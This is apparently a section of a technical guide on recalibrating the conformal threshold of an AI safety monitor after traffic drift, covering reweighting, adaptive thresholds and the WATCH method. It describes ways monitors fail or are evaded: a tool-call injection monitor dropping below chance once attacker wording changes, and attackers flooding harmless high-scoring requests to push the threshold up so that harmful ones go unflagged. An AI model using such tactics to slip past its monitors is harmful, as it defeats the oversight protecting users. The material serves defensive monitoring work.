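When a drift alarm reflects a lasting change in the traffic, the operator has to decide whether the threshold of 0.83 still works and, if not, how to replace it. Collecting a new reference set is the most reliable method. Other methods, which reuse the old scores or adjust the threshold continuously, can fail without any visible sign.

### How wrong a frozen threshold can be

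Total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines it as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event:

TV(*P*, *Q*) = sup |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)|, over all events *A*.

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap.

If the harmless live conversations are at distance *d* from the harmless reference ones, the false alarm rate is at most the target plus *d*. With a target of 1%, a harmless conversation has at most a 1% probability of scoring above the threshold under the reference distribution. By the definition of *d*, that probability can be at most *d* higher under the live distribution. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) introduced bounds of this kind for conformal methods. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman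 and colleagues, 2026) applies the same argument to any loss between 0 and 1.

A distance of 0.05 would allow up to 6,000 false flags a day, but the bound is often far above the actual rate. Suppose a fifth of the assistant's harmless conversations are now in Portuguese, but none of the reference conversations were. The distance is at least 0.2, so the bound is at least 21%. If the monitor flags 1% of the Portuguese conversations and 1% of the rest, the actual rate is still 1%.

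The email experiment shows roughly how loose the bound can be on real text. Bista and colleagues found that a simple text classifier identified which collection an email came from with 97.7% accuracy. For two equally common sources, that accuracy would require a distance of at least 0.954, so the bound would be about 96%. Yet BERT's false alarm rate rose to only 2.1% when the source of the email changed. The comparison is approximate because the classifier distinguished more than two collections, and some of them contained phishing.

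Comparing scores instead of texts gives a tighter bound, because the monitor flags a conversation based on its score alone. For a fixed threshold, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance between the two score distributions can replace *d*, because it is the largest difference between their flag rates at any threshold. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) points out that KS distances are often much smaller than total variation distances. They are also easier to measure, since two samples of scores are enough to compute one. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls it impractical to estimate total variation without knowing the two densities.

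A KS distance *d* of 0.014 raises the bound on the false positive rate from 1% to 2.4%. That is about the smallest distance that a daily test with 10,000 reference conversations can detect. The assistant's operator can get better information from reviewers, who already read every flag and can count how many were wrong. The bound matters more for missed harm, which reviewers don't see. A threshold that misses 20% of the collected attacks misses at most 20% + *d* of live ones, but *d* is unknown for attacks that haven't been collected.

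### Collecting a new reference set

The most direct response is to repeat the reference phase on current traffic. Bista and colleagues likewise recommend that, after any change to the scorer, developers freeze it, collect fresh harmless examples, score them, recompute the ranks and only then deploy. The new threshold has the full conformal guarantee as long as traffic stays like the new sample.

The operator again draws 10,000 of the assistant's conversations from a full week, and reviewers judge only the highest-scoring ones. They would read only about 400, even if 5% of the traffic had become harmful and 60% of the harmful conversations scored near the top.

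The main drawback is the week's wait. If the false alarm rate has doubled to 2%, reviewers will get about 7,000 extra false flags in that time. The operator could set a temporary threshold from a smaller sample on the first day, but it would be less precise and would not reflect weekend traffic.

A compromise is to combine old and new reference data and give the old data less weight. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* shows that the guarantee then weakens by at most a weighted sum of total variation distances, so examples unlike the current traffic weaken it only slightly if their weights are small. The operator has to choose the weights by judgement, because the distances are unknown.

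Recalibrating a threshold can restore a monitor's error rate, but it can't repair a monitor that no longer ranks harmful traffic above harmless traffic. Rahman and colleagues showed this in LLM agents that call tools. Their monitor scores how strongly untrusted text influenced each argument of a call, such as the account number in a payment, and allows the argument if the score is below a threshold. Their target was to let through violations in at most 2% of the arguments that decide where an action goes. When they removed the attacker's exact wording, the AUROC of a monitor based on text overlap fell from 0.76 to 0.39, which is worse than chance. A single frozen threshold then let through violations in 4.8% of arguments on average and 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating the thresholds separately for each type of argument cut this to 0.04%, but blocked or altered 84% of harmless arguments.

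If the target were a false alarm rate instead, the new threshold would flag 1% of harmless conversations, as intended, but might miss almost all of the harmful ones. The operator therefore has to rerun the monitor on the collected harmful examples after every recalibration.

### Reweighting the old scores

If only the mix of conversations has changed, the old reference scores may still be usable with different weights. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each reference example by a density ratio,

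*w*(*x*) = (density of *x* in live traffic) / (density of *x* in the reference data).

For a new conversation *x*, reference conversation *i* gets the share

*p*ᵢ = *w*(*x*ᵢ) / (*w*(*x*₁) + … + *w*(*x*ₙ) + *w*(*x*)).

The threshold is the lowest reference score at which the shares of all conversations with that score or lower add up to at least 1 − α. The rule treats the new conversation as scoring above every reference score, so its share is not included in this sum. If all the ratios are 1, this is the ordinary conformal rule.

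Suppose medical questions rise from 5% to 20% of the assistant's harmless conversations before exams. Each medical conversation in the reference set then has a weight of 20/5 = 4, and each of the others has a weight of 80/95, or about 0.84. Of the 100 reference conversations that score above the old threshold of 0.83, 40 are medical and 60 are not. Their weights add up to about 210 out of a total of 10,000, so the old threshold would now flag about 2.1% of harmless traffic. If only 17 medical and 30 other conversations score above 0.90, their weights add up to about 68 + 25 = 93, so raising the threshold to about 0.90 would bring the false alarm rate back under 1% without new labels.

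The method assumes that the correct verdict on any given conversation has not changed. It also can't help with a kind of conversation that is missing from the reference data. If the reference data had no Portuguese conversations, for example, there would be no examples to give more weight to.

Estimating the ratios from unlabelled live traffic can also raise a monitor's threshold just when harmful requests are increasing. If requests for help with chemical weapons increase, conversations about chemistry become more common, and harmless chemistry conversations in the reference set get more weight. Those conversations tend to score high, so the threshold rises. The ratios should describe only harmless live traffic, which means someone has to remove the harmful conversations first.

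Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements of aircraft wing sections, with prediction intervals that should contain the true value 90% of the time. They shifted the test data by sampling some inputs more often than others, and repeated the experiment 5,000 times. Ordinary conformal intervals contained the true value 90.2% of the time without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighted intervals contained it 90.8% of the time with the shift, but the researchers had created the shift, so they knew the exact ratios.

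The weighted results also varied more between repetitions, because unequal weights make a sample less informative. A common measure is the effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

In the exam example, it is about 6,800 instead of 10,000. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) shows that a single huge ratio need not make the threshold unreliable. Reliability depends on how much the ratios vary overall, measured by the chi-squared divergence, and on the average of the largest ratios, which for a 1% target means the average over the 1% of live traffic with the highest ratios.

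### How the weights collapsed

In practice, the ratios are unknown, and people usually estimate them by training a classifier to tell live inputs from reference inputs. If the classifier gives an input three-to-one odds of being live, the estimated ratio is 3, apart from a constant factor that cancels out.

Leong tried this on his four safety classifiers, using 300 harmless reference prompts and the classifiers' embeddings, which have 768 to 4,096 dimensions. He limited each ratio to the range 0.1 to 10. The system returned a set of possible verdicts ("safe", "unsafe" or both) that should contain the right one 90% of the time, and it abstained unless the set held exactly one verdict. The table shows how often the set contained the right verdict when the traffic switched to public jailbreaks.

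| Classifier | Before the switch | After, no weights | After, with weights | Effective sample size, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 82.5% | 98.5% | 88 |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 79% | 81% | 300 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 54% | 56% | 300 |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 69% | 76.5% | 300 |

For three of the four classifiers, the weights had almost no effect. With so many dimensions and so few examples, a simple logistic regression could separate reference prompts from live ones perfectly. It gave every reference prompt a negligible chance of being live, so all 300 ratios fell to the lower limit of 0.1, and weighting every prompt equally is the same as not weighting at all. The system raised no error, and the effective sample size was 300, which normally means no correction is needed. The same happened with paraphrased prompts and adversarial suffixes.

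The small gains that remained were partly accidental, because Leong's code gave each new prompt a fixed weight of 1 instead of its own ratio. With reference weights of 0.1, this raised the cut-off from the 90.3rd to the 93rd percentile of the reference scores, regardless of the traffic.

The separation could come from overfitting rather than a real shift. Leong randomly split ordinary Text-Moderation embeddings into two groups, with no shift between them, and the regression still classified 94% of its training examples correctly, but it did no better than chance on new examples. Even without a shift, 30% of the ratios fell to the lower limit.

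Compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions before estimating the ratios prevented the collapse for the two large classifiers. On the jailbreak traffic, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. However, the 69% is ShieldGemma's coverage without weights, and the collapsed weights had already raised it to 76.5%, so compression may account for only 13 of the 20.5 points gained. ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again with 64 dimensions, and both classifiers' weights collapsed with 128. Leong tested the recovery only on this kind of shift.

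These gains are weak evidence that reweighting would work on a real monitor. All the reference prompts were harmless and all the new ones harmful, so the labels had changed along with the inputs, which the theory doesn't cover. A set that contains both verdicts is always right, so the system could score well by abstaining, and Leong didn't measure how often it did. After compression, Llama Guard's effective sample size was only about 20, while a 1% false alarm target needs at least 99 reference examples even with equal weights.

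An operator who reweights should therefore check what share of the ratios are at a limit, and test the result on a few hundred freshly labelled conversations. But reviewers can set a new threshold for the assistant by reading 100 to 400 conversations, so reweighting would save little labelling. It makes more sense when labels are expensive and a few known groups, such as languages or customers, account for the change. The operator can then compute the ratios by counting the conversations in each group.

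### Adjusting the threshold after each error

Adaptive conformal inference doesn't need to know how the traffic changed. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep a working level αₜ and compute each threshold from it instead of from the fixed target α. After each outcome, they update the level:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. For a monitor, an error would be a flag on a harmless conversation. A lower level means a higher threshold and fewer flags.

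With a 10% target and a step size of 0.02, one error lowers the level by 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018, and each success raises it by 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002. Nine successes therefore cancel out one error, and the level keeps moving until one outcome in ten is an error.

The long-run error rate approaches the target whatever the traffic does. After *T* outcomes, the level has changed by γ × (*T*α − number of errors). It can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1, because at a level below 0 the monitor flags nothing, makes no errors and so pushes the level back up. At a level above 1, it flags everything and the level falls. The difference between the average error rate and the target is therefore at most

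(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γ*T*),

where α₁ is the starting level. With a starting level of 10% and a step size of 0.02, that is 46/*T*, or 4.6 percentage points after 1,000 outcomes and 0.46 after 10,000.

This guarantee covers only the average over time, so a monitor that flagged every tenth conversation regardless of score would also satisfy it. Low targets also make the step size hard to choose. At the assistant's 1% target, a step size of 0.02 would make one false alarm lower the level by 0.0198, from 0.01 to below 0. The monitor would then flag nothing for about the next 50 harmless conversations, along with any harmful ones among them. A step size of 0.0001 avoids this, but the average is then guaranteed to be within one percentage point of the target only after about a million conversations, or ten days. Adjustment can be faster in practice if the starting level is nearly right.

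A larger step follows changes faster but makes the threshold less stable. Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 to predict the volatility of 12 stocks with a 90% coverage target. On the four stocks they show, the fixed method's coverage strayed far from 90%, for example on the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method's coverage stayed within the range expected from chance. They picked those four because the fixed method had clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method did well on all 12. In their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), they warn that much of the theory assumes a reference distribution that never changes. After a shift, the right level can swing widely, so it is better to refresh the reference scores as well.

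Besanson (2026), in *Green SARC*, tested the method on a change in conversation length. His system predicts an upper limit on the tokens in an LLM's next reply, so that an agent can stay within a budget. He calibrated the limit on short conversations from a public collection of ChatGPT logs and applied it to long ones, aiming for 90% of replies to fall within it. The frozen limit covered 98.8% of replies, so it was too high and would have rejected work that fit the budget. The adaptive version, with a step size of 0.02, covered 90.0%.

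Token counts are an ideal case because the true count is available as soon as a reply ends. A monitor's false alarm is confirmed only when a reviewer clears the flag. The same method could still work for the assistant with a short delay, since reviewers read every flag and nearly all unflagged conversations are harmless. But the software should update the level only after reviewers have finished a whole day's flags. If it counted every unflagged conversation immediately and ignored flags still in the queue, a backlog would look like a run of successes. The threshold would then fall, the monitor would raise more flags, and the backlog would grow.

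The method can't control missed harm in the same way, because random audits find too few misses to keep the level up to date.

### WATCH

Continuous adjustment can hide a change that someone should investigate. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, combine adjustment with an alarm. WATCH corrects for mild changes in the inputs and alerts the operator to changes it can't correct. It runs two betting tests, of the kind that detect changes in live scores, side by side:

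1. The input test looks only at whether new inputs resemble earlier ones. Its wealth grows when they don't.
2. The main test looks at how far each prediction was from the true answer. It starts with equal weights on the calibration examples.
3. When the input test passes a set level, WATCH starts estimating density ratios and uses them to weight the main test and the prediction intervals.
4. WATCH raises an alarm if the main test's wealth passes the alarm level.

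The main test bets against two claims at once, that the correct answer for a given input has not changed and that the estimated ratios are right. The two tests together suggest a cause:

| Input test | Main test | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth grows | No alarm | A mild change in inputs, which the weights have corrected |
| Wealth grows | Alarm | A change in inputs too large for the weights to correct |
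| Wealth stays low | Alarm | A change in the correct answers |

Prinster and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts the risk of sepsis from a patient's age. If the patients are somewhat younger, a correction is enough. The monitor should raise an alarm if the patients are much older than any in the training data, or if a new microbe appears that is unusually dangerous to children.

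In a test on medical spending data, the researchers made a harmless change to the mix of people after 500 cases. The standard betting test raised an unnecessary alarm, although the prediction intervals had become more reliable than they needed to be. WATCH raised no alarm and narrowed the intervals, which still contained the true value about 90% of the time. On photographs with increasing brightness distortion, WATCH raised no alarm at the mild and middle levels but did at the most severe one.

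When the correct answers changed, WATCH needed an average of 116, 190 and 173 labelled examples to raise an alarm on three datasets, while Podkopaev and Ramdas's test of the error rate needed 537, 603 and 803. The weights don't explain WATCH's speed, since the standard betting test was about as fast. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test raises an alarm only when there is enough evidence that the error rate has risen, while a betting test can respond to other changes in the pattern of errors.

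Earlier versions of the paper claimed that weighted p-values are independent in general, but a counterexample with three observations disproved this. Prinster and colleagues corrected the theory after publication by adding a condition that their own test satisfies, so their experimental results stand.

WATCH needs the true answer for every example it tests, which the assistant's operator has for only a few hundred conversations a day. Nearly all of those conversations are harmless, so they reveal little about missed harm. WATCH also relies on density ratios to weight its examples. If live and reference embeddings were perfectly separable, as in Leong's study, it would give almost all the weight to the new example. The p-value would then be close to a random number, whatever the example's score, and the main test could not gain wealth. The operator would see the input test growing without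 an alarm and conclude that the weights had corrected for a mild change. Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on tables and small images, so whether this would happen with LLM embeddings is untested.

### Should the threshold adjust itself?

The main argument for adjusting thresholds automatically is that it is faster. If a person has to notice a change, collect a week of data and approve a new threshold, reviewers get the wrong number of flags in the meantime. If traffic drifts all year, someone would have to repeat this process many times. For similar reasons, Leong recommends a rolling reference window for drift detection in long deployments, although he has not compared it with a frozen one under gradual, harmless drift.

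But a threshold that follows unlabelled scores can hide a rise in harm, which is why the operator froze it. If it always flags the top 1% of conversations, it still flags 1% when harmful traffic grows from 0.1% to 5%. Even a monitor that ranked every harmful conversation above every harmless one would then miss four-fifths of the harmful ones. Reviewers would see only correct flags and think the monitor had stopped making mistakes.

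If the threshold is recalibrated using only conversations that people have verified as harmless, harmful conversations can't raise it, however common they become. The same is true of the adaptive update if it counts only flags that reviewers have judged to be false alarms. In both cases, harmful conversations that reviewers mislabel as harmless can still raise the threshold.

Attackers can still raise a threshold that is updated from verified data. They could send 1,500 harmless fictional murder plots a day from many accounts, all scoring 0.95. Reviewers would correctly label them harmless, and a new 1% threshold would have to be at least 0.95. Harmful requests that score 0.90 would then not be flagged.

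Limiting the size of each adjustment slows such an attack but doesn't stop it. If the threshold can rise by at most 0.01 a week, it can still go from 0.83 to 0.95 in twelve weeks. The limit gives operators time to notice, provided they can see the accumulated change.

The operator can use the original reference data for that purpose, as a second baseline. The system keeps computing which conversations the original threshold would have flagged, and reviewers read a random sample of those that the current threshold lets through. In the murder-plot example, these would score between 0.83 and 0.95, the range where the newly missed harm would be. To catch slow changes, the operator should compare live scores with both the original reference and the latest one.

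Requiring a person to approve every change is the safest rule, but it gives up much of the speed of automatic correction. A reasonable compromise is to let software lower the threshold as long as reviewers have time for the extra flags, since lowering it can't cause new misses. Raising the threshold lets more conversations through, so a person should first review the sample of newly unflagged conversations and the detection rates on the collected attacks before deciding whether to approve it. If reviewers are overwhelmed before anyone can approve a higher threshold, the operator can send the extra flags to an LLM for a few days.

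### When recalibration is worth its cost

Rahman and colleagues propose recalibrating only when the measured shift nears the point where a fixed threshold lets too many violations through. They gradually added noise to their monitor's scores and compared the total variation distance with the rate of violations that got through. With a fixed threshold for each type of argument, that rate exceeded the 2% limit once the distance reached about 0.41. The operator would therefore rescore recent records, estimate the distance, and leave the threshold alone while the distance is well below that point.

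The distance predicted the violation rate poorly, although the idea is sensible. The correlation between the two was only 0.10 for these thresholds and 0.19 for a single frozen threshold. At each of the nine noise levels, the fixed thresholds let through violations in only 0.5% to 1.0% of arguments on average, whereas the total variation bound would have allowed 43% at a distance of 0.41. The crossing point also applies only to the monitor and kind of noise tested, so another operator would have to find their own by experiment.

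Recalibrating a threshold that still works can make it worse. In a separate test with eight changes of model or attack, Rahman and colleagues' frozen conformal thresholds met the 2% limit every time and let through no violations. After recalibration on labelled data from the new conditions, the thresholds met the limit 97.5% of the time. When a threshold happens to be stricter than necessary, recalibration removes its safety margin and adds the chance variation of a new sample.

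For the assistant, the share of harmless conversations that reviewers find among the flags is a better trigger for recalibration than any distance. The original sample of 10,000 conversations left the false alarm rate uncertain between about 0.8% and 1.2%, so a rate within that range is no reason to act. If the rate stays outside it for a full week, whether at 2% or 0.5%, and the cause looks permanent, the operator should recalibrate. A low rate matters because the threshold is higher than the reviewers' time requires, and the monitor is missing harm it could catch. If the cause is temporary, such as exam season, the operator can wait or reuse the threshold from the previous year's exams after checking it on current conversations.

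A rise in harmful traffic alone doesn't require recalibration, because the threshold depends only on harmless conversations. If audits find more missed harm while the false alarm rate stays at 1%, recalibration will produce nearly the same threshold. To catch more of the harm, the operator has to retrain the monitor or accept more false alarms.
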